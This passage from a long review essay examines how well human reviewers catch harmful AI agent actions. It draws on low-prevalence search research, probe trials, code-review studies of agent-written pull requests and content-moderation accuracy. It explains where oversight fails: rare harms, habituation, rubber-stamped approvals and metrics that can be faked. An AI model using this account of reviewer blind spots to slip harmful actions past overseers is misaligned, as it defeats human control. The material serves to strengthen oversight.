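| 1% | 99 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 157 |

In the top three rows, both kinds of error count equally. The catch rate falls from 84% to 10%, although the reviewer is just as skilled and no more tired. Raising the threshold is sensible at 1% prevalence because it reduces the total number of mistakes. In the running example, a reviewer who kept the threshold at 1 would miss only one or two of the harmful actions but wrongly stop 157 harmless ones. With the threshold at 3.3, the reviewer would make fewer than 10 mistakes in total, nearly all of them misses.

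The last two rows show how to undo the shift. If a miss is counted as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold returns to 1 and the catch rate to 84%, with 157 needless stops a day. A deleted production database is surely worse than 99 delayed test runs, so a company would want its reviewers near the bottom of the table. But the reviewer has to deal with every false alarm, while the harm from a miss usually comes later and affects somebody else, so the reviewer may well act as if the two errors were about equally bad.

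Real people adjust their threshold less than the formula's optimum would require. An unbiased observer who misses 7% of targets at 50% prevalence has a *d′* of about 3. At 1% prevalence, if misses and false alarms count equally, that observer would miss about half of the targets when using the best threshold, whereas Wolfe's volunteers missed 30%. The 10% in the table is therefore best read as showing the direction of rarity's effect on a reviewer, not as a forecast.

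The theory also distinguishes remedies that improve judgment from those that only make people say "stop" more often. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the catch and false alarm rates correspond to a *d′* of roughly 1.3 with the barest prompt and 1.8 with the best display. The best display made people slightly more inclined to refuse, but most of the gain came from helping them tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

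### A selected queue may be harder to judge

Selective review raises prevalence, and based on the table, this alone could lift the catch rate from 10% to 62% if sensitivity (*d′*) stays at 2. Sensitivity may be lower for a queue of suspicious-looking actions, because the check has already removed the obviously harmless ones, leaving few easy cases. At 20% prevalence, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, a fall in *d′* from 2 to 1.5 cuts the catch rate from 62% to 43%, and a fall to 1 cuts it to 19%.

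With the good risk ranking in the running example, the reviewer saw 100 actions, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones. If *d′* is 2 and misses and false alarms are counted as equally bad, a reviewer using the best threshold would stop about 3.3 harmful actions a day, compared with about 1 when reviewing every action. This advantage would disappear if the harder queue lowered *d′* below about 1.3.

How far sensitivity falls depends on whether the check and the reviewer use different information. If both judge a command by the same signs, the harmless actions left in the queue are the ones that look harmful to the reviewer, and raising prevalence doesn't help a reviewer who already uses the best threshold. The check has to use other information, such as what the user asked for or what a script will do when it runs.

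### What the experiments show together

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest synthesis of this research, is a meta-analysis that combines 62 effects from 29 publications. Each effect compares how people searched when targets appeared in 1% to 30% of trials with how they searched when targets appeared in 40% to 60%.

The criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), and larger gaps in prevalence produced larger shifts. Sensitivity (*d′*) showed no reliable change, with an estimated difference of 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). In the worked example, too, the threshold moves while *d′* stays the same.

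As far as the data can show, professional radiologists and security officers shifted their criterion no less than untrained people did. So although hiring experts may raise *d′*, it probably won't protect a company from the effect of rarity.

Feedback made the problem worse. When people learnt after every trial whether they had been right, their criterion shifted by almost one standard deviation more than it did without feedback. Caruso and colleagues explain that, when targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Reviewers of agent actions seldom get formal feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect for them. But an approval that leads to no visible trouble works much like feedback that the reviewer was right. If the approved action was harmful but the damage is slow to appear, the reviewer wrongly learns that it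 was safe to approve.

The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may be because studies with weak results went unpublished, but differences between tasks could also explain this. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects had enough data to include. Most of the low-prevalence conditions used rates between 2% and 5%, so there is little evidence about rates below the 1% in the running example, and many real review jobs may have rates that low.

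### Studies that found little or no effect

In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013), ten radiologists missed only 1.5% of cancers, which appeared in 2% of the images, but 4.3% of bullae, a usually harmless kind of lesion that appeared in 40%. The radiologists' knowledge of which lesions are dangerous seems to have outweighed the effect of rarity. Ten novices missed 11.5% of the cancers and 6.7% of the bullae, which fits the usual pattern of missing rare items more often, but the difference could have been due to chance. The task was easy because the lesions differed visibly in shade. Half of the images contained a lesion, so the radiologists never went more than a few images without finding one, unlike someone approving 1,000 agent actions.

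Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people often see a rare target but press the "absent" button out of habit, and that most such misses disappear if people can correct their last answer. Peltier and Becker report that later experiments, including their own, failed to replicate this, and that Mitroff himself later published evidence that people miss targets more often when they are rare. An undo button is still worth having because it takes little effort to add, but it can't be the main remedy.

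The effect also disappears in some tasks when people get no feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells in which people became stricter about what counted as a hazard or a cancerous cell at low prevalence only if they received feedback. In some simple sorting tasks without feedback, people did the reverse and widened the rare category to include milder cases. A reviewer who sees few dangerous commands might likewise start refusing ones that are only unusual, which would raise the false alarm rate.

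*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) challenges the standard explanation. In the experiment, 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and in 50% for the others. After a quarter of the searches, they said whether they had been thinking about the task. Mind wandering predicted misses so well that knowing how often the T appeared added little. On this account, people miss rare targets mainly because they get bored and their attention drifts.

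Dewis and colleagues conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect too. Oddly, the low-prevalence group clearly reported more mind wandering only on displays that contained a T. Participants couldn't know in advance whether a display would contain a T, so their attention beforehand can't have depended on it. Finding the T may have convinced some of them that they had been concentrating, in which case their reports were partly a result of finding it rather than a cause.

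### Telling the causes apart

A company that runs seeded tests can find out which cause is at work by changing one thing at a time.

| Cause | What to vary | Sign that this cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | Position of the seed in the shift, after practice at the true prevalence | Misses rise with hours worked and fall after a break |
| Rarity | Share of harmful items in the queue | With more harmful items, misses fall and false alarms rise |
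| Habituation | Appearance of the prompt, with the same mix of actions | Misses fall when the prompt looks new, then creep back |
| Reliance on a check | Whether the reviewer sees the check's verdict | Reviewers miss more of the same seeds when the verdict says "safe" |

The failures in Anthropic's study were common from the start, so time on task can't be the main reason for them. The study didn't vary how common harmful items were or how the prompt looked, so it can't separate the other causes.

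The false alarm rate helps to distinguish a reviewer who is reluctant to stop actions from one who is inattentive. The reviewer with a *d′* of 2 and a threshold of 1 catches 84% of harmful actions and stops 16% of harmless ones. If this reviewer approves half of all actions without reading them, both rates halve, to 42% and 8%. A reviewer who reads everything but has raised the threshold until the catch rate is also 42% stops only 1.4% of harmless actions. Both miss the same share of harmful actions, but the inattentive reviewer needs fewer prompts or better working conditions, while the reluctant one needs a reason to refuse more readily.

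### Probe trials and fake threats at airports

If people miss rare targets because they expect so few, showing them more targets should help. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* by mixing known targets into a search. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among similar-looking Ls, with a real target in 10% of 250 displays. Some students also received 50 extra displays, scattered through the task. Each of these probes contained a T, which was circled after the student responded. The probes raised the share of displays with a target to 25%. Students found significantly more of the real targets with probes than without, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Others received the extra displays in a single block, with targets in half of them, and improved about as much.

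In later experiments with two different targets, the gains were moderate. Probes raised the share of real targets that people found from 68% to 76% in one experiment and from 69% to 74% in another. The benefit also depended on whether the probes resembled the real target. When every probe contained a T, people became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os, the other target. Eye tracking showed that this was because people looked first at the shapes that resembled the target they had seen most often in probes.

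Probes based on deleted files may therefore not help reviewers of agent actions catch leaked passwords. But the letters shared almost no features, and real harmful commands may share more. Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples of a broad category, such as weapons, would improve detection of all of it.

People benefited from the probes even without feedback on them, although those who received feedback did better overall. This doesn't contradict the meta-analysis, because people mostly learn from feedback on every item that nothing was there, while they learn from feedback on probes that something was. A company can therefore reveal a probe at once if it wants to keep reviewers alert rather than measure their catch rate.

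The number of probes needed is a serious obstacle to reviewing every action. To raise prevalence from 1% to 25%, the level in the first experiment, the reviewer in the running example would need 320 probes (fake harmful actions) a day on top of the 1,000 real actions. With the good risk ranking, about 23 probes would be enough.

Airports already use a version of this method. Threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and alerts screeners as soon as they spot the fake. Many countries require it. Airports use it mainly to train and monitor screeners, who must retrain if their monthly results fall below a standard. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the performance data are classified, so outsiders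 can't tell how much of the improvement extends to real threats that don't look like the fakes.

### When more catches mean more false alarms

Adding fake targets doesn't always improve judgment. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) looked for a better system than the one in Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In their alternative, one person read each image, and readers used the time saved to read extra images that always contained a target. This raised the prevalence readers experienced from 4% to 44% without adding to their workload. The researchers told participants about the fakes because a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists.

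People found more targets in the alternative system. But in an experiment with blurred discs that imitated tumours, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, with no sign of better sensitivity. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. Most participants were students looking at artificial images, and only seven pairs did the double screening in each experiment, so the result is weak evidence of how radiologists would perform.

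The judgment that 20% is too many false alarms also comes from medicine, where each one frightens a patient and leads to further tests. Refusing a harmless command does less harm, especially if the agent can find another way to do the task. But in the running example, a 20% false alarm rate would interrupt the agents almost 200 times a day if the reviewer saw every action, compared with about 18 times if the reviewer saw only the 100 selected actions.

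Other ways of encouraging people to report more targets have the same drawback. Kunar and colleagues asked untrained volunteers to look for cancers in mammograms and falsely told one group that they were missing about 40%, twice the supposed average. The group then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and its ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without didn't change significantly. When the researchers gave false feedback about both kinds of error, false alarms rose and misses didn't fall. Stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses and required no deception.

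Rewards can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same. When rarer targets earned higher rewards, prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward. A reviewer offered a bonus for catching harmful actions would still learn from the queue that such actions are rare, which would work against the bonus.

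Choosing reviewers by direct testing may be more promising. Peltier and Becker found that five quick measures, including working memory and introversion, together explained more than half of the variation in how well students found rare targets. The best single predictor was accuracy in a short search where half the displays contained a target, with a correlation of 0.67. A company could use a similar test, which takes minutes, whereas measuring someone's performance at 1% prevalence takes weeks. The students who did best with rare targets also spent much longer on empty displays, with a correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and time. If people had to review every AI action, reviewers this careful would soon fall behind.

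## How code review changes with practice and load

In code review, one programmer reads another's changes before they are added to a shared program. Software teams have weighed careful reading against speed for half a century, and AI agents now write a growing share of the changes. Many projects keep public records of their reviews, so researchers can follow the same reviewers through months of real work, which none of the experiments on approval prompts did.

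### What reviewers do and what records they leave

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, an author submits a set of changes as a "pull request". The reviewer compares the old and new versions, can comment on individual lines, and then approves the changes, requests others, or gives feedback without a verdict. One pull request from an agent may contain the results of hundreds of actions. The agent has already finished by then, so a reviewer can spend an hour on the pull request without interrupting a task. Lessons from code review therefore apply only partly to approval prompts, as the survey of 203 developers also suggested.

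Several records help show whether a reviewer actually examined a change. The time spent on the review shows whether the reviewer had long enough to read the change. Comments and requests for changes show that the reviewer found something to say about it. Defects discovered after approval show what the reviewer missed, but they may take months to appear, and some never do.

### Reading speed

The oldest numbers come from IBM. Michael Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* describes a formal method in which about four people study the code separately, at 125 lines an hour, and then go through it together at 150. Teams found fewer errors after two hours but recovered after doing something else, so Fagan advised at most two two-hour sessions a day, enough for a team to cover about 600 lines.

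Fagan's most impressive result was for a program at the insurer Aetna, where inspections of the design and code found 82% of the errors. That figure counts only errors found by the end of six months' use, so the true share could be lower. The Aetna team inspected code at 539 lines an hour, more than three times the rate Fagan gave for operating systems, so the result doesn't show that good inspection requires a rate as slow as 150 lines an hour. Fagan worked for IBM and published in its journal. He later sold his method through his own company, according to *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, a book from a firm with a rival product.

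That firm, Smart Bear, produced the limits that many programmers still quote. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, written by Smart Bear, summarises 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco over ten months, covering 3.2 million lines. It recommends reviewing 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code. Cisco's developers used Smart Bear's review software, which its founder called "our tool" in an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's.

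The full results are more ambiguous than the advice suggests. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a programmer's critique on mikeconley.ca, reports that Smart Bear took its defect counts from a sample of 300 reviews, 61% of which found no defects. Reviewers who read faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. But reviewers found roughly 15 defects an hour whatever the size of the change, so someone reading 300 lines an hour would find 50 defects per 1,000 lines, and someone reading 1,000 lines an hour would find 15. The faster reader has missed more only if the two pieces of code were equally faulty, and people may well read quickly because the code is simple. The study had no control group to test this. The average review also covered 1,280 lines, over three times the recommended maximum, although a few huge changes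 may have raised the average.

In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added explanatory notes before the review, and reviewers found very few defects in those changes. Smart Bear concluded that authors had corrected their own mistakes while writing the notes. According to a post on mikeconley.ca, the notes more likely made reviewers less critical. The disagreement matters more now because AI agents usually submit an explanation with their code.

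*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) gives better evidence that review speed itself affects the share of defects found. The study analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs and found this effect after allowing for differences in ability between developers. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in the code. The developers were checking their own work under a training method called the Personal Software Process, so people reviewing somebody else's code might do better or worse. The Software Engineering Institute developed that method, and a member of its staff sat on the committee for Paulk's earlier dissertation on the same kind of data, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005). Paulk observed there that teams may hold every required review and still read faster than the rules recommend,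 so a record showing 100% review would not reveal whether the reviewers read too fast.

What reviewers look for can matter as much as their speed. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review a change containing two security flaws. Telling them to look for security problems made them eight times as likely to detect the flaws. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when it listed only points relevant to that change. Each participant did only one review, so the study doesn't show whether the instruction would still work after many reviews.

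### 400 reviewers of agent-written code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared people's early reviews of agent-written pull requests with their later ones. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such pull requests in public projects between January and July 2025.

| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
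|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of people's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and the difference is largest when comparing the first and last tenths. Approval rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and didn't change for the rest. Only 5 of the 400 reviewers approved every agent request they reviewed, and 52 never approved one.

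The rise was clearest for GitHub's Copilot, whose reviewers became more approving by 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). The changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were smaller and could have been due to chance. But Yu and colleagues found rises of about 9 points for Copilot, Devin and Codex among people who had reviewed more than one agent. They suggest that the change was in the reviewers, although too few people had reviewed two agents often enough for a firm conclusion.

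Reviewers' approval rate for agent-written requests rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July. Their approval rate for human-written requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers didn't become more lenient towards everyone.

### Better code would look much the same

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality and concede that better code could also explain the rise. All four agents received updates during 2025, and even a perfect reviewer would approve more code and comment less if the code improved.

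The comparison with human-written code doesn't rule this out, because approval would rise for agents alone if agents improved and people didn't. Developers may also have started giving agents the easier tasks and keeping the harder ones, which would make the two approval rates diverge.

The median agent-written request stayed about the same length throughout the period, but this doesn't show whether the code improved either, because code can improve without getting shorter.

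A more promising test compared two predictors of approval, the date and the number of agent requests a person had already reviewed. Approval should follow the date if the agents were improving. The number of past reviews predicted approval better, but for any single reviewer the two rise together, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for separating them. Experience can also lead to better code, because someone who uses an agent every week learns which tasks suit it and how to describe them, and may then review the result.

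The main evidence for habituation is that people who approved more also commented less, with a correlation of −0.56. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more often but inspect just as closely. However, comment counts measure how many problems a reviewer wrote about, not how closely the reviewer read. GitHub's design also links approvals to comments, since a reviewer can approve without writing anything but must write something to submit a comment-only review.

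The higher approval rate could by itself explain almost all of the 22% fall in inline comments. The share of reviews that ended without approval fell from 72.1% in the first tenth of reviews to 57.6% in the last tenth. If approvals carried no comments, the other reviews averaged 1.40 comments each at the start and 1.37 at the end. Some approvals do carry comments, so this calculation is rough, but the fall in comments adds little to the evidence from the approvals themselves.

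The study is therefore good evidence that people's verdicts on agent-written code change with practice, but much weaker evidence that they miss more defects. Researchers could test whether reviewers miss more by planting known defects in the code, or by comparing how many defects later surfaced in code that each reviewer approved early and late in their experience.

### Longer waits and less reading

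The median time between the opening of a request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of people's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. This time is measured from when the agent submits the code, so it includes nights, meetings and other reviews that came first, and an increase doesn't necessarily mean more careful reading. A developer who finds a request in the morning and approves it after two minutes may have a recorded time of 13 hours.

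Yu and colleagues suggest that requests spent longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time reading. The queue is a plausible explanation for the wait, but the suggestion about reading is a guess because the records contain no reading times. To measure reading, a team would have to record when the reviewer opened each file and when they gave a verdict, and even then the reviewer might have a file open without reading it.

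### More code for the same attention

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied pull requests from 224 organisations involved in AI. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the period up to June 2026 than in early 2024.

Someone other than the author continued to review about 80% of requests without detectable AI use, but human comments per 1,000 lines in those reviewed requests fell to 46% of their early-2024 level. In reviewed requests with signs of AI use, they fell to 36%. A manager who tracked only whether each change was reviewed would have missed the drop in comments on requests without detectable AI use.

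If each contributor produces 2.8 times as much code and that code gets 36% to 46% as many comments per line, the total number of comments has stayed level or risen by up to about 30%. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a median by an average. It suggests reviewers may be doing as much work as before but spreading it over far more code. A reviewer who used to read 400 lines a day at 200 lines an hour needed two hours. With 2.8 times as much code, the same pace would take over five and a half hours, and finishing in two hours would mean reading about 560 lines an hour.

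Comments per line also fell for code with no sign of AI use, so growing familiarity with agents can't be the whole explanation. This comparison is imprecise, though, because the detection methods miss some AI-written code. Reviewers could also be reading just as carefully but leaving fewer comments per line because the code is longer or more repetitive.

Reviewers may be checking in other ways too. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey with 239 respondents, reviewers ranked eight activities by the time they take. For AI-written code, running the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 to 4.91, while writing feedback moved down from 5.25 to 6.06. A reviewer who runs the code without commenting may be more careful than one who comments only on variable names. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that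 AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny or more mistakes to correct.

Comments on agent-written code can be instructions to the agent as well as reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-written pull requests in its data received no review, and that other AI agents did much of the reviewing on the rest. People often took part by telling the agent what to do next. A comment such as "now add the tests" shows that somebody is steering the agent, but not that they have read its code.

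### Silent defects in the laboratory

Public records rarely show which approved changes were faulty. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) knew which code was faulty because they planted the defects. In their experiment, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a visible fault that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

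Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), even though two of every three tasks began with faulty code, a far higher rate than most reviewers of agents would see.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example revealed nothing. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero. The researchers traced how far people got on each of the 71 tasks:

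| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than the rules required, and nearly all of them would have looked diligent in an activity log. But many had asked the agent that wrote the code to check it, or had rerun an example that could not reveal the fault.

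People were usually confident even when they had left defects unresolved. They rated their confidence on 43 of the tasks with unresolved defects, and chose 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of them (79%). Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a better warning sign. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have convinced them that they had been careful.

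People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes went on repairing the code, so the difference in checking time was smaller. People who resolved the defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Measuring attention by keystrokes would therefore rank them below people who missed the defect.

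With practice, participants in this experiment went from resolving 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, they had seen how their first solutions performed, and some said they then suspected a trap. Reviewers at work seldom get such clear feedback on what they missed. Skill also mattered. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

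After a visible failure, people seemed to relax again once they had completed a single task with correct code. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between.

This result is fragile. Only six people were in the group with a correct task in between, and the silent defects varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but one more catch among the 11 would have made it statistically insignificant on a simple test. The published success rate of 40% for all silent defects that followed a visible failure means 14 of 35, but the two groups contain only 13 successes. People who had already seen a visible failure did no better overall than people who hadn't. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.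 The experiment would be worth repeating with more people, because reviewers see long runs of successes from an agent that is usually right.

### Signs a team should watch

No single number in a review record can prove that a review was careful, but some can prove that it wasn't.

| Sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reading speed | A verdict on 600 lines after three minutes, or 12,000 lines an hour, means nobody read them all | That a slow reviewer was reading |
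| Approval rate over time | That verdicts have changed | Whether the reviewer or the code changed |
| Requests for changes | That a reviewer still objects to some code | Whether the objections concern serious defects |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | That written feedback is getting thinner | Whether people are testing the code instead |
| Time from request to review | That a queue is growing | How long anyone spent reading |
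| Reviewer's confidence | Very little | Whether the code is correct |
| Defects found after approval | Real misses | Recent misses, and those nobody has noticed |
| Seeded defects | The catch rate for defects like the seeds | The catch rate for other kinds |

Several signs together are more informative than one. If approvals rise and comments fall while later defects stay rare, the code has probably improved. If later defects rise too, the reviewers are probably missing more. The team should compare defects per approved change, because a project that merges three times as much code will have more defects even with equally good review.

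Yu and colleagues recommend a second look at long unbroken runs of approvals. This makes sense in code review, where someone who approves 42% of requests has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of approving any given ten in a row, if the requests are unrelated. The same check would be useless for approval prompts, because a perfect reviewer in the running example approves 99% of actions and would approve 50 in a row about 60% of the time.

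Managers can also make these measures unreliable by rewarding reviewers for them. A reviewer who needs more comments can write trivial ones, and one who needs a slower reading speed can leave the page open. Fagan insisted in 1976 that managers should never use inspection results to appraise programmers.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a check that is harder to fake. An independent auditor picks a piece of finished work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody can, the organisation pauses any release that depends on the work until somebody understands it. A small team could try a simpler version by choosing a few approved changes at random each month and asking the reviewer what each one does and how it could fail. A reviewer who can't answer probably didn't understand the change when approving it, though a careful reviewer may have forgotten after several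 weeks.

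## Content moderation: how speed affects accuracy

Content moderators decide which posts stay on a social media platform. Unlike code reviewers, who mostly set their own pace, they have often worked to targets measured in seconds.

Moderators work through a queue of posts flagged by users and software, deciding on one post at a time. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a New York University report that draws on interviews with former moderators, describes the job Christopher Gray began in 2017 with a Facebook contractor in Dublin. Gray reviewed possible pornography and clicked "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing", the last of which covered the post with a warning. He says supervisors expected a decision every 30 to 60 seconds, or 600 to 800 posts in an eight-hour shift, and that he got through 1,000 when the queue backed up. Facebook says its contractors don't enforce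 quotas and moderators can take as long as they need.

### Seconds per post

People who decide faster usually make more mistakes because they have gathered less evidence. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy tradeoff. In the simplest model, every second adds the same amount of independent evidence, so sensitivity (*d′*) grows with the square root of the time spent. The table applies this model to a hypothetical moderator who, at 600 posts a shift, misjudges 10% of harmful posts and 10% of harmless ones.

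| Posts per eight-hour shift | Time per post | Share wrong | Mistakes per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 82 seconds | 5% | 16 |
| 600 | 48 seconds | 10% | 60 |
| 800 | 36 seconds | 13% | 107 |
| 1,000 | 29 seconds | 16% | 160 |

Raising a moderator's load from 800 posts to 1,000 adds 53 mistakes, or more than one for every four extra posts. The extra posts leave less time for each of the original 800, so the moderator gets more of those wrong too.

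The model underestimates mistakes when moderators work slowly. At 80 posts a shift, or six minutes per post, it predicts almost none, but real moderators would still disagree about what the rules mean.

The evidence on how pace affects accuracy is mostly testimony. Valera Zaicev, another Dublin moderator whom Barrett interviewed, checked 60 to 80 posts a day in Russian and other languages during his first year. After he moved to a different building, his target rose to 350. He says that quality fell and that moderators under this pressure tend to leave up material that should perhaps come down. But the move also cut him off from Facebook's own experts on the region, so the higher target may not be the only cause of the drop in quality.

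Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded in 2018 that moderators made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten. At that rate, they would have made over 300,000 mistakes on the three million posts that users and software flagged each day. The error rate is an average for the whole company, so it doesn't show how many of the mistakes were due to speed.

### What an error rate counts

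Facebook's goal was 98% accuracy, as judged by quality auditors. A moderator who made the right decision but picked the wrong reason from a long menu also lost a point. Moderators could dispute these marks, and Clifford Jeudy, who worked in Tampa, estimates that he got two-thirds of his "errors" overturned. At that rate, a moderator first scored at 94% would end up at 98%. Gray and a colleague, Sean Burke, say they lost their jobs because their scores slipped to the mid-90s.

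More time would not settle every dispute over moderation. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), three trained native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. They agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful, but more about the most extreme ones.

Official filings contain little information about human accuracy. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy for automated moderation but not for human decisions, as Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the platforms' figures for the second half of 2025. Precision is the share of stopped posts that broke the rules. Recall, or catch rate, is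 the share of rule-breaking posts that the system stopped.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube (user content) | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Facebook reported perfect accuracy for a system that missed almost half of the violations. This is possible because violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, software that catches half of the violations and raises no false alarms is right 99.95% of the time. An accuracy figure for approval prompts would be just as uninformative.

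The table is a poor guide to which platform moderates best. YouTube reported a recall of almost 100% for advertisements, so its 0.15% for user content may reflect a different way of counting. Trujillo and colleagues also found that X marked nearly all its decisions as manual even though it made them almost instantly.

Appeals don't show how many moderation decisions are wrong, because many people never appeal. Davy describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, roughly doubled its actions against nudity and sexual content. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had probably removed more posts by mistake, but the true number is unknown.

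### Queues ranked by severity

Social media platforms can't have people check every post. Tonneau and colleagues counted 375 million public tweets in one day. Twitter had about 1,500 moderators in 2020. That many people, each working eight hours, would have about a tenth of a second per tweet.

Facebook used to show moderators reported posts largely in the order they arrived. Moderators spent most of their time on user reports, many of which concerned minor or plainly harmless posts. By the time of Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), software was ranking posts for review instead. Meta lists the three main factors as severity, how quickly people are sharing the post, and how likely it is to break the rules. When the software is nearly certain that a post breaks the rules, it may remove the post without human review. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of moderation queues, sent posts to reviewers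 by similar criteria, including views and a classifier's estimate of how likely a violation was.

Software can rank content well even when its verdicts are unreliable. No cut-off that Tonneau and colleagues tried flagged most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Since only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, a moderator who read only those top-scoring tweets would find about 4.5% of them hateful, almost 16 times the usual rate. The moderator would never see the other half of the hateful tweets, so reading only the top-scoring tweets would catch more hateful tweets than reading everything only if the moderator recognized more than twice the share of the hateful tweets they read.

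The highest-ranked tweets are also hard to judge. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, 38% were merely offensive, with aggressive or profane language but no attack on a protected group. Sensitivity is likely to fall in such a queue because the harmless items share the features that make the harmful ones look suspicious.

Ranking doesn't remove the need for staff. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a queue ranked by likely hatefulness and early engagement (a stand-in for how many people would see each tweet). With the number of moderators Twitter reported, the queue prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. About 1,000 moderators would have achieved a large reduction for German tweets, but Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many. For English, preventing 80% of exposure would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

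The audit found no clear sign that Twitter prioritized more harmful tweets for removal. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to have disappeared than other hateful tweets, and neither were tweets with more engagement. Calls for violence were so rare that the audit could have detected only a large difference. Even so, a company that ranks actions by severity should check whether its reviewers stop more of the severe ones.

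### Meta's change in January 2025

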